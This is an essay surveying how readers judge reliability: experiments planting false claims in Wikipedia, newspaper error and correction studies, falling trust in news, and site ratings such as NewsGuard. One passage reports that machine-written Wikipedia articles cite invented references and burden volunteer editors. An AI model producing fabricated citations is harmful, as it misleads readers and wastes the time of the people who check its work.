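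The raw data that Magnus put online for *Fibs in the Wikipedia* list 36 fibs, and editors dealt with 18 of them. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, but this covers only the fibs that got a response. Sixteen of the 18 responses came within nine hours. In the next 39 hours, editors dealt with only two of the 20 remaining fibs. The drop is steep even allowing for the fact that some of the early removals came in batches. Volunteers were inspecting fresh changes, and a fib that survived the first inspection would probably remain in the article.

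Editors quickly removed a false claim that Hegel had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, but missed one that J.M.E. McTaggart had owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. They removed some false claims for reasons other than their being false. The user who cut an invented nickname for Heidegger called it "undue weight to trivial assertion", and the one who removed made-up paintings attributed to Foucault sent a scripted warning about unsourced content. A false claim that David Hume had a career as a wrestler went unchallenged for 52 hours, until a vandal added sexually explicit nonsense to the same article. An editor removed the nonsense at once and, two minutes later, tagged the wrestling claim as needing a citation.

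Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the experiment and found "surprisingly similar results".

### How a hoax acquires a footnote

Made-up claims that survive the first few days can last for years. In about 2011 a student credited a university friend, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the electric toaster, and supplied a doctored photograph of the supposed inventor. The article stayed up until 2022.

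Such hoaxes can become more convincing over time. According to the technology site Inverse, someone first adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a source. A journalist in a hurry repeats it, and a later Wikipedia editor cites the journalist's article in support of the claim. A reader who follows the footnote will then find a real publication that supports the claim, even though the journalist took it from Wikipedia.

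A footnote can also become unreliable after an editor adds it in good faith. Scientific journals sometimes retract papers that prove to be wrong, and Retraction Watch reported in *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years* that Wikipedia articles often keep citing them.

### Why the usual checks work badly

Magnus argued in 2009 that Wikipedia undermines all five checks that readers apply to other sources. Several of these checks fail because Wikipedia's editors have already applied them to the articles.

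A reader's own sense of what is plausible adds very little when she judges a Wikipedia article, because editors with much the same sense have already removed the claims she would find implausible. Suppose that nine in ten of the claims people add are false, and that editors keep every true claim and remove 95 percent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 true ones and 45 false ones survive, so 31 percent of what remains is false, and all of it looks plausible. Magnus deliberately chose a grim starting figure. If only one claim in ten were false to begin with, about one in 180 of the surviving claims would be false. In both cases the editing helps the reader, especially one who would have believed the wild claims.

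Checking a source's track record has the same weakness. Alice, Magnus's imaginary reader, knows a little about black holes and finds that the article gets those points right. But many other readers know the same points, and one of them would have corrected any mistakes. The rest of the article could still have been written by cranks. The check is useful only if she knows things that most users don't.

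Volunteers soon tidy the grammar and formatting of a crank's writing on physics, even if they know no physics, so readers can't rely on bad prose to spot it. Cross-checking can also mislead, because many websites copy Wikipedia. A word-for-word copy is easy to recognise, but one made a year ago may differ enough from the current article to look like an independent source.

Magnus thinks the variety of Wikipedia's contributors, rather than the missing byline, makes it hard to judge articles by authority. People believe the *New York Times* without knowing anything about the reporter because they know something about the newspaper. He compares Wikipedia's contents to "claims made in New York" rather than claims made in the *New York Times*. Even an expert's recommendation can go out of date. Magnus trusted an astrophysicist who linked to Wikipedia articles on his website, but someone might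 have rewritten an article by the time Magnus followed the link.

None of this shows that Wikipedia is unreliable. If an encyclopedia's editors caught every implausible error, it would be excellent, but its readers would still be unable to spot the plausible errors that remained.

The writer Cory Doctorow had replied that readers should look at the page histories and talk pages. Harvey Einbinder had wanted Britannica to date its articles, and Wikipedia goes further than print ever did by dating every change. A reader who saw that someone had added the claim about Hume's wrestling the day before, from an anonymous address, would have had good reason to doubt it. Magnus agreed that histories expose recent fibs, but pointed out that they don't expose myths. Believers polish an urban legend over the years, and the record of their edits looks much like that of a good article improving. Reading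 histories is also slow, and people mostly go to Wikipedia to save time.

### How well readers judge an article

Some evidence suggests that page histories could help readers who saw them. In 2008 Aniket Kittur, Bongwon Suh and Ed Chi used page histories to make a graphic that showed readers how stable an article was and how its editors had behaved. The graphic changed how much people trusted the article, across several kinds of page. This shows that readers will respond to such information when they are given it, but not that they would look for it themselves.

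Without that help, readers judge an article by how the page looks. Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen asked readers in 2010 to judge articles of varying quality and found that they relied mainly on features of the text, the references and the pictures. These cues have some value, since careful editors tend to add references, but an unreliable article can have them too, as the picture of the toaster inventor shows.

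In a further experiment, published in 2011, the same two researchers varied the accuracy of the articles. People who knew the subject trusted the inaccurate articles less, while the trust of people who didn't know it hardly changed. Most participants in both groups trusted the articles in every condition. This is close to the worst case for matching trust to accuracy in single articles, because the people who most need an encyclopedia can't tell when it is wrong.

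An earlier study seems to point the other way, though its evidence is weak. In *An empirical examination of wikipedia's credibility*, Chesney (2006) asked research staff to rate either an article in their own field or a random one. The experts found the articles more credible than the non-experts did, although they also reported mistakes in 13 percent of them. If the experts were right, the non-experts trusted Wikipedia too little. But the two groups read different articles, and the sample was small, with about one in five of the 258 people approached taking part. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *getting beyond accuracy in the wikipedia debate* suggested that academics are simply cautious outside their own subjects. Such general caution doesn't show whether they could have picked out the articles with mistakes.

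Readers could judge articles better by opening the cited sources, but they rarely do. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 percent of page views (0.56 percent on desktop computers and 0.13 percent on phones). No one clicked on 93 percent of the 24 million different web addresses that the articles cited. Desktop readers more often held the cursor over a footnote long enough to read it, but still in only 1.4 percent of page views.

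A general reluctance to follow links doesn't explain this, because people do leave Wikipedia when they want something that is on another site. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) found that the link to a subject's official website, in the box at the top of many articles, had a click rate of 2.47 percent.

Piccardi and colleagues think that most readers who open Wikipedia's references want information the article lacks, and this is probably right, though click counts can't settle why people clicked. Readers clicked on references in 0.68 percent of views of short articles, compared with 0.27 percent for similar long ones. When the researchers followed 120,000 articles that had grown over six months, clicks fell as the articles got longer. Readers also clicked on references more often in weak articles than in good ones of the same length, perhaps because they sensed poor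 quality and went to check. But they were also drawn to references about births, deaths and marriages, and to ones they could read for free, which looks more like curiosity.

### A few checkers and many readers

Wikipedia works even though so few readers check anything, because everyone reads the same page. When one person removes an error, every later reader benefits, including those who would never have noticed it.

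Suppose one reader in a thousand recognises a false claim and removes it. On average, about a thousand people will see the claim before it is removed. That takes less than two and a half hours on a page with 10,000 visits a day, but a hundred days on a page with ten.

The two pages therefore expose about the same number of people to each error, but a visitor to the busy page is much less likely to see one. If each page gets one such error a year, the chance is about one in 3,650 on the busy page and better than one in four on the quiet page. Busy pages attract more vandals, but even with a hundred times as many false edits, a visitor to the busy page would be only about a tenth as likely to see one.

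Piccardi and colleagues found that about 83 percent of the Wikipedia articles that anyone opened had fewer than 300 views in four weeks. At that rate, an article needs at least 13 weeks to reach a thousand readers. The false claims in Seigenthaler's biography stayed up for 17 weeks. But most reading happens on busy pages, so the average visit is much less likely to meet an uncorrected error than a visit to the average article.

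The volunteers who inspect new edits complicate this calculation, since they check changes whether or not anyone visits the page. They are the main protection for rarely read articles, but Magnus's results suggest that they check a change once and then move on. There are also far fewer of them than readers. Wikipedia has more than 600,000 active users, meaning people with accounts who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. About 45 percent of them work on the English edition, which has some seven million articles, or roughly 26 for each active editor.

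A division of labour like this can make readers' trust well founded without making them any better at judging articles. This resembles Michaelian's view of testimony, in which listeners do well because speakers are mostly honest. Readers who believe a widely read article are usually right to, but for reasons they have probably never thought about. They are likely to be just as confident in an article that only ten people a day read.

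### From banned source to first stop

Over the next fifteen years, the warnings gave way to praise. Avieson argued in *Editors, sources and the go back button* that Wikipedia kept out false claims during the COVID-19 pandemic while Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain them. In 2021, two researchers at the University of Canberra wrote that Wikipedia is trustworthy and that students are wrongly told to avoid it. *Research Citations Building Trust in Wikipedia* (2024) surveyed researchers whose work Wikipedia cites and found that they generally trusted how its editors had used it, though being cited gave them some reason to be pleased. Even those who thought an article had the emphasis wrong valued the link to their work.

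Professional fact-checkers also came to use Wikipedia. When they land on an unfamiliar website, they often leave to find out what others say about it, a method called lateral reading, and Wikipedia is a common first stop. They use its articles for a quick outline of who runs the site and for footnotes to follow, rather than believing whatever the articles contain. This is close to the one use that Magnus could recommend without reservation in 2009. According to the click figures, very few ordinary readers follow the footnotes.

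Magnus, in *It took me years to write it* (2023), thinks that the panic over Wikipedia largely "faded away rather than being resolved", as people came to accept the site as not all that bad. He reports an objection from the computer scientist Jim Hendler that Wikipedia's community had changed its practices to meet some of the complaints.

Magnus's two experiments partly support his view. Editors responded to planted errors about as well in 2007, when professors were banning the site, as they did 15 years later, when professors were defending it. If trust had followed the speed of correction, it should have stayed the same. But at least the first experiment couldn't have detected some of the most important reforms, because it used articles about dead philosophers and the strictest rules protect living people. It also didn't measure how accurate the articles were before Magnus added the errors.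 Wikipedia probably improved and people probably got used to it, but nobody seems to have measured both closely enough to say which mattered more.

### Fewer visitors

Wikipedia turned 25 in January 2026. According to Pew Research Center, people viewed its pages about 508 million times a day over the previous decade. Page views measure use rather than trust, and they have begun to fall. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, reported that recent human page views were roughly 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their links. Automated programs viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

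*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google made these summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France at any point that year. The paper compares visits from search engines before and after May 2024 for about half a million articles that exist in both English and German. Average monthly visits fell from 4,222 to 3,559 (15.7 percent) for the English versions and from 624 to 557 (10.8 percent) for the German ones. If visits to the English versions had fallen only as much as visits to the German ones, they would have averaged about 3,764. The actual figure is 5.45 percent lower, which is the estimated effect of the summaries and amounts to about 100 million lost visits a month. A similar comparison with French gives 4.82 percent.

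The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved together, as it had in the months before. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported that Google disputes the use of these referral counts. The figure could also understate the effect on people who saw a summary, because only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. The data stop in December 2024, before the summaries reached most of Europe.

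Someone who reads Wikipedia's facts in a summary doesn't see the "citation needed" tags or the article's edit history, and can't correct an error on the spot. If one reader in a thousand fixes an error, a page that loses half its readers will keep its errors twice as long, unless patrolling editors catch them first.

The patrols also have more to do. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), summarising an article in *The Guardian*, reports that editors are spending their time checking huge amounts of machine-written text that may contain errors. Such text is written in good encyclopedic prose and can cite invented references, so an editor may have to look up every source to discover that an article is worthless, even though it took only a minute to produce. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia let administrators delete such articles without the usual discussion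 if they contain clear signs that no human reviewed them, such as references that don't exist.

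## Newspapers: accuracy, corrections and readers' trust

Wikipedia readers can remove a mistake themselves, but newspaper readers can only ask the editor for a correction, which will appear after most people have read the story. Newspaper readers therefore need to know in advance which papers to believe, and for much of the nineteenth century they had little evidence to judge by.

### How papers came to carry signs of reliability

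On 25 August 1835 the New York *Sun*, a two-year-old paper that sold for a penny, began a series about life on the Moon. It reported that the astronomer John Herschel had seen beavers that walked on two legs and people with bat wings. Herschel was a real astronomer, and he was in South Africa with a large telescope at the time. The *Sun* claimed to be reprinting his findings from the *Edinburgh Journal of Science*, which had closed a few years earlier. One of its reporters, Richard Adams Locke, had made them up. The paper could borrow a famous name and a learned journal at little risk, since checking meant writing to Edinburgh and waiting weeks for a reply. The *Sun* never formally retracted the story.

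Most American papers of the time openly supported a political party, which often helped fund them through printing contracts. Readers could predict a paper's slant from its party loyalty, which was risky to fake because the paper could lose those contracts. But they couldn't tell from that loyalty whether a particular report was true.

In 1846 several New York papers began sharing the cost of news from the war with Mexico, an arrangement that grew into the Associated Press. The agency supplied papers of every party, which gave it a reason to keep opinion out of its reports. Historians disagree about how far this explains the neutral style of later journalism. An agency credit was hard to fake for long because rival papers received the same dispatches. In May 1864 the journalist Joseph Howard forged an Associated Press report that President Lincoln was calling up 400,000 more men, hoping to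 profit from a rise in the price of gold. Two New York papers printed it. Readers noticed that the other papers hadn't, and the agency disowned the report the same day. Lincoln had soldiers close both papers for several days, even though the forgery had fooled their editors.

Bylines also come partly from the Civil War. In 1863 General Joseph Hooker ordered the reporters with his army to sign their dispatches so that he would know whom to blame. Signed news stories became common only in the twentieth century. A false story under a byline can end the reporter's career, but only if someone exposes it. Jayson Blair resigned from *The New York Times* in 2003, and the paper then found problems in 36 of the 73 articles he had written in about seven months. In one, he described tobacco fields and cattle pastures that did not exist around the home of Jessica Lynch, a soldier captured in Iraq. Her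 family noticed but did not complain to the paper.

Papers also began to put opinion on its own page, though an editor could do this and still slant the news. Disguising advertisements as news became riskier in 1912, when Congress required papers that used the cheap postal rate for periodicals to mark paid articles as advertisements, with fines of $50 to $500 for breaking the rule.

In 1923 the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code that called for accuracy, a clear line between news and opinion, and prompt correction of serious mistakes. Members faced no penalty for breaking it. Some wanted to expel Frederick Bonfils, whose *Denver Post* had dropped its attacks on an oil magnate after he agreed to pay, but the society decided instead to make compliance voluntary.

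Libel law could cost a paper far more, because people can sue for damages when a false report harms their reputation. A reader therefore has some reason to think that a rich newspaper has checked an accusation against a named private citizen. The law offers much less assurance about other claims. Nobody could sue over the bat-people, and a wrong date rarely damages anyone's reputation. Since 1964, American public officials have also had to prove, to win a libel suit, that the paper knew its claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

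Printed corrections are the only one of these signs directly about a paper's own mistakes, and publishing one is somewhat embarrassing. But a paper can run a corrections column that omits most of its errors, and readers have no way to tell.

### Three years of news from Russia

The best-known early test of a newspaper's accuracy examined a paper with most of these signs. In *A Test of the News*, Lippmann and Merz (1920) studied how *The New York Times* had covered the Russian Revolution. They chose the *Times* for its reputation and resources, and Russia because the subject aroused strong feelings. They went through more than 1,000 issues, from March 1917 to March 1920.

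Because they couldn't check each day's reports against an independent record, they took a few large events that nobody disputed afterwards, such as Russia's separate peace with Germany and the defeat of the anti-Bolshevik generals, and asked whether the paper's readers would have expected them. In most cases, readers would not have. The *Times* reported on 91 occasions that the Bolshevik government had nearly fallen or was about to fall. It also reported atrocities and other events that never happened.

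This standard is partly unfair, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. But sensible forecasts should miss in both directions, and nearly all of these missed in the direction the paper's editors and the American government hoped for. Lippmann and Merz called it a case of "seeing not what was, but what men wished to see". They blamed the paper's reliance on officials, anonymous semi-official statements and correspondents too close to the old Russian nobility.

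Opinion had also entered the news pages. A front-page headline of 20 May 1918, preserved in Harvard University's *New York Times Headlines*, called the Bolsheviks the "foe" and used "Russia" to mean the side they had overthrown. Buying a second newspaper would have helped a suspicious reader only if its reporters relied on different informants.

### Asking the people in the story

Lippmann and Merz's method works only for subjects on which later events have made the truth clear. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota found a method that works for ordinary local news. In 1936 he cut 1,000 stories out of three Minneapolis dailies, mailed each to someone named in it, and asked what was wrong. Of the 591 stories he could use, 46 percent contained an error.

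American researchers have used versions of this method ever since. Scott Maier, a journalism professor who had spent almost 20 years as a reporter, listed the main studies in a paper of 2005. The journalist Stray reproduces his figures:

| Researcher | Year | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
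| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

The 2005 study was by far the largest. Maier and his colleague Philip Meyer sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers, and 68 percent came back. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that in 48 percent of the stories, the person consulted found at least one factual error, such as a wrong name, number or date, a misquotation or an inaccurate headline. The figure of 61 percent also includes subjective errors, meaning statements that may be technically correct but mislead. The most common of these was leaving out essential information.

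Most of the factual errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), they averaged 2.8. Misquotations appeared in 21 percent of stories, bad headlines in 15 percent and wrong names in 3.4 percent.

A newspaper can have an error in half of its stories and still get nearly every fact right. In a related study of ten papers, described by Slate, people found 2,615 factual errors in roughly 2,480 stories, or just over one per story. Nobody counted the facts in those stories, but if a typical story contained 30 checkable local facts, the papers got between 96 and 97 percent of them right.

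### How far to believe the complaints

People in a news story can tell whether their names are spelled correctly, but they also care how the story portrays them. European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) points out that they may be too closely involved to judge accuracy well, so error rates based on their judgments could be too high.

Tillinghast (1982), in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, took such complaints back to the reporters, using four weeks of stories from two dailies in San Jose, California. Reporters usually conceded errors in information that came from the person complaining or was about them, such as "Jiminez" for Jimenez, or a loss of $250,000 that should have been $2.5 million. They disputed much of the rest. One shopkeeper said the story had left out that a robber threatened him with a knife; the reporter thought the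 man had been shaken and later forgot what he'd said. Another man objected that the story called his store a "shop." Tillinghast also cites a study in which reporters accepted half of the factual complaints but only 5 percent of the subjective ones.

Reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes, so the truth probably lies between the two accounts. If reporters were right about every complaint they disputed, factual errors would fall by about half. Subjective errors would almost disappear, which is a good reason to rely on the 48 percent figure rather than the 61 percent one.

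The high error rates don't seem to be merely a product of touchy interviewees. An Irish study from 2009 offers a partial check, because its researchers verified some stories themselves. Porlezza and colleagues report that only 25 of the 54 items were free of errors. The other 29, or 54 percent, had at least one, which is close to the American results. With so few items, the real figure could easily be anywhere from 40 to 67 percent.

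Charnley's method can also miss errors, especially the kind that Lippmann and Merz found. It works well for mistakes such as a wrong address, but people can correct only what they know about, and they are unlikely to report a falsehood that they supplied. If someone had sent the *Times*'s Russian stories to the officials quoted in them, the officials would probably have marked many as accurate.

### How few errors papers correct

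In a paper he presented in 2007, Maier next looked at how often newspapers corrected their mistakes. He used 3,600 local news stories from ten dailies, leaving out sports, columns and reviews. About 69 percent of the people he contacted replied, and they found factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had printed corrections for 23 of those stories, or slightly under 2 percent. The best of the ten corrected 4.2 percent of its flawed stories.

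Many editors hadn't heard about the errors. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one person in ten told the newspaper. Of the rest, some thought the mistake too trivial to mention, while others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate. People said they had reported errors in 130 stories, but those complaints produced only four corrections. If everyone had complained with the same success, the papers would have corrected about 38 stories instead of 23.

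Journalists were more optimistic. Maier cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. But in 2009 *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating to 2004.

A long corrections column can be hard for readers to interpret because it may be a sign of a careful paper. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's press critic argued that the increase reflected the paper's efforts to collect complaints by email and a free telephone line rather than a decline in its reporting. He is probably right. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. Its journalists are very unlikely to have become 20 times as careless, so the policy probably explains most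 of that increase.

If one newspaper makes 1,000 errors and corrects 2 percent of them, it prints 20 corrections. If another makes 500 errors and corrects 20 percent, it prints 100. A reader who takes corrections as a sign of inaccuracy would trust the first paper more, though it makes twice as many errors. Porlezza and colleagues see the same problem inside the newsroom, where a reporter who admits every mistake may look worse than colleagues who don't.

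Readers learn little from the corrections themselves. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, two journalism researchers at Iowa State University found that only 30 percent of corrections specified when the error had happened, and very few described how it had happened. Even so, the European Journalism Observatory cites studies in which American readers welcomed corrections and saw them as a way for papers to regain credibility.

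### Do readers notice who published a story?

A newspaper's reputation can guide belief only if readers take account of where they read something. Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on this, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students articles on four disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each topic had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Half the time, either version ended with the name of a source most students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and half the time with one they didn't, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Beforehand, 94 percent of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 percent had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

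The students learned as many facts from the distrusted names as from the trusted ones, but they changed their minds less often. Hovland and Weiss calculated the net shift in opinion, which is the percentage of opinions that moved towards an article's position minus the percentage that moved away. It was 23.0 percent for trusted names and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones.

Four weeks later the difference had gone. The shift had shrunk to 12.3 percent for the trusted names and grown to 14.0 percent for the others. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the name that had made them doubt it. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Among students who had at first disagreed with an article from a distrusted name, 93 percent could recall the name right afterwards and 55 percent a month later.

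Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and they had to read the articles, whereas newspaper readers can choose what to read. The experiment also had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made the argument more convincing or *Pravda*'s made it less so.

Later research broadly supports the immediate effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues in which credible sources changed attitudes by about 0.4 standard deviations more than other sources did, a modest effect. It also cites an experiment in which readers of an invented article on superfoods moved further towards the article's view when it carried the name of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* than when it carried that of the tabloid *Bild*.

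The sleeper effect proved harder to reproduce. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and his colleagues reported that it appeared reliably when people learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message, as Hovland and Weiss's students had. A newspaper's name is usually at the top of the page, so it may offer better protection than the 1951 result suggests. A correction or warning that comes later is more likely to lose its effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false political news, found that the warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned. The effect of a label can fade even when people see it at the start. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants gave product claims much lower ratings when a label identified them as advertising, but the label made far less difference at a later test.

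People reading news online may not rely much on the publisher's name. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 2,217 Americans real headlines, some with a large logo of the publisher and others with no publisher shown. The logo made no significant difference to whether people thought a headline was accurate or wanted to share it. One likely reason is that headlines from disreputable sites tend to look implausible anyway, so the name adds little. The name would matter more when a disreputable site publishes a believable falsehood or a reputable one reports something true but surprising.

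Readers can also trust an outlet's name because of its politics rather than its record of accuracy. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* found that people were more likely to believe misinformation from outlets that shared their politics, even when the researchers had invented the outlets and there was no track record to judge.

### Fifty years of falling trust

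Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s how much they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share who said a great deal or a fair amount fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 50 percent by 2005 and 28 percent in September 2025. The share who considered the news accurate also fell. In 1985, 55 percent of Americans said that news organisations generally get the facts straight. In a 2009 Pew survey cited by Porlezza and colleagues, 29 percent said so and 63 percent said that stories were often inaccurate.

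The latest international figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37 percent of respondents trusted most news most of the time in 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets.

Charnley found factual errors in 46 percent of newspaper stories in 1936, and Maier found them in 48 percent in 2005. The European Journalism Observatory concluded that American papers had become more error-prone, but it compared Charnley's figure with Maier's total of 61 percent, which includes subjective errors. Maier thought his study supported the public's impression that the press is full of mistakes. But trust can fall to a level that the error rate seems to justify even when accuracy hasn't fallen.

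Studies closer together in time are not much more help. Tillinghast found errors of either kind in 47 percent of stories in 1980, which would suggest that accuracy had declined by 2005, but Blankenburg had already found them in 60 percent in 1968. The studies covered different papers, and accuracy varies a lot between papers. In Maier's sample, the share of stories with factual errors ranged from 42 percent at the best paper to 57 percent at the worst. There could be a moderate fall in accuracy within these numbers, but there's no sign of one large enough to explain the 22-point drop in trust between 1976 and 2005. The later fall in trust is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2005 study on the same scale since American newsrooms lost much of their staff.

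Perhaps readers just found out about errors that had always been there, because the web made mistakes easier to expose and some papers admitted more of them. In a 1999 survey for American newspaper editors, nearly a quarter of readers said they saw factual errors, other than spelling and grammar, at least once a week. People in Maier's study trusted a newspaper less when they found more factual errors in its story. The number of errors had a correlation of −0.45 with trust in the story but only −0.24 with trust in the newspaper, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how they rated the newspaper. Part of that correlation may exist because people who dislike a newspaper look harder for its mistakes.

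Comparisons between news outlets and between countries don't show a strong link either. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (Beede and Mulnix, 2017) compared seven large American outlets and found no straightforward relationship between basic errors and credibility. The Swiss people whom Porlezza and colleagues surveyed found factual errors in 60 percent of stories, more than the Americans did, yet rated their newspapers higher, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.1. The Swiss may have been stricter about small mistakes. Wider knowledge of errors probably did some damage to trust, but no one has tracked what readers knew about them over the years.

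The evidence that politics affects trust is much stronger. In Gallup's polls, 51 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans trusted the media in 2016. Two years later, with Donald Trump in the White House and attacking the press almost daily, 76 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans did. Newspapers can't have become that much more accurate in two years, and greater accuracy wouldn't explain why trust rose so much more among Democrats. By 2025, trust had fallen back to 51 percent among Democrats and to 8 percent among Republicans.

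Something similar may be happening elsewhere. In the 2026 survey, trust fell most in the Philippines, by 10 points. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, links this to deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media, and a shift towards social media and video. This explanation is plausible, but Chua does not test it. GIJN reports that opinions of public service news in the same survey differed widely by ideology in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States.

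Partisan distrust may still sometimes be justified. Counting misspelled names won't reveal whether a newsroom believes what it wants to believe, as the *Times* did about Russia. Americans who distrust the press mention bias even more often than inaccuracy, according to WNYC Studios' *Newspaper Errors*. But when Maier surveyed people who had appeared in one North Carolina paper, those who complained of bias mostly blamed reporters for not taking the time to give context and all sides, and seldom saw a political agenda.

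The survey questions also mean something different now. An American who answered Gallup in 1976 was probably thinking of a local paper and three television networks. In 2026, more people worldwide got news from social media and video platforms than from news organisations' own sites or from television, so "most news" now includes much that no editor has seen. Jim Egan, the Reuters Institute report's lead author, says that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. As Pfänder and Altay noted, trust in particular outlets also tends to rise with fact-checkers' ratings. So people who say they distrust most news can still know which newspapers to believe.

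## Ratings and labels for news sites

People may learn which familiar newspapers to believe, but that doesn't help them judge a website they have never seen. In 2016 a site called The Denver Guardian, which looked like a city newspaper's, published a made-up story. According to ProMarket, people were at one point sharing the story 100 times a minute.

One remedy is for a third party to investigate each site on readers' behalf and publish a verdict. Steven Brill, co-founder of NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, argued that this is much more feasible than checking individual articles. A rating can also be in place before a site's next story appears, while a fact-check has to come afterwards. Readers still have to trust someone, but they can judge one rater instead of thousands of sites.

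### How NewsGuard scores a site

Brill founded NewsGuard in 2018 with Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its analysts are journalists who judge each website on nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives the points for each:

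| What the site has to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Keep news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveal who is in charge | 5 |
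| Name its writers and give contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none, and adds them up to a score out of 100. It considers sites that score below 60 unreliable. It doesn't score satire sites or sites that mainly host users' posts, and in 2020 it put Wikipedia in the second group.

The score measures reliability only indirectly. If a site published many false stories and failed the first two criteria but passed the rest, it would score 60, just enough to be rated "Credible with Exceptions". A site that published nothing false would score 57.5, and NewsGuard would call it unreliable, if it printed no corrections, mixed opinion with news, and didn't name its owner, editor or writers. Such cases are probably rare, since careless sites tend to be careless in several ways.

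The standard for corrections is also fairly low. A site can pass by publishing one clear correction a year, provided it doesn't repeatedly leave serious falsehoods uncorrected. A daily newspaper that corrects only 2 percent of its flawed stories, the average in Maier's study, could easily meet this standard.

Before failing a site on any criterion, the analyst tries to contact it for comment. NewsGuard prints relevant replies in a "Nutrition Label", a report that gives the evidence for the score and names the people who worked on it. A site can also file a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes, or change its practices to earn a better score. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some improvements are easy, since a site can gain five points by adding its writers' names and contact details without making any story more accurate.

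NewsGuard charges readers $8 a month and takes no money from the sites it rates. Its other customers include technology companies, researchers and, according to its list of revenue sources, advertising agencies. A site with a low score can therefore lose advertising even if none of its readers see the score.

### Certificates and crowds

NewsGuard rates sites without being asked, but certification schemes require newsrooms to apply. The best-known scheme is the Journalism Trust Initiative, run by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. An outlet answers questions about its ownership, editorial rules and handling of errors, publishes the answers, and can then have an outside auditor check them. The auditor examines the newsroom's procedures but doesn't judge whether its stories are true. A certificate is some evidence of care, but the lack of one means little, because many good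 newspapers have never applied.

A third approach is to ask ordinary people. Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would let users rate how much they trusted news sources, and many critics expected partisanship or ignorance to spoil the results. Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested the idea in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. They asked two groups of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, to rate 60 sources, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories.

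In a study by Pennycook and Rand, Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally, the participants' trust ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

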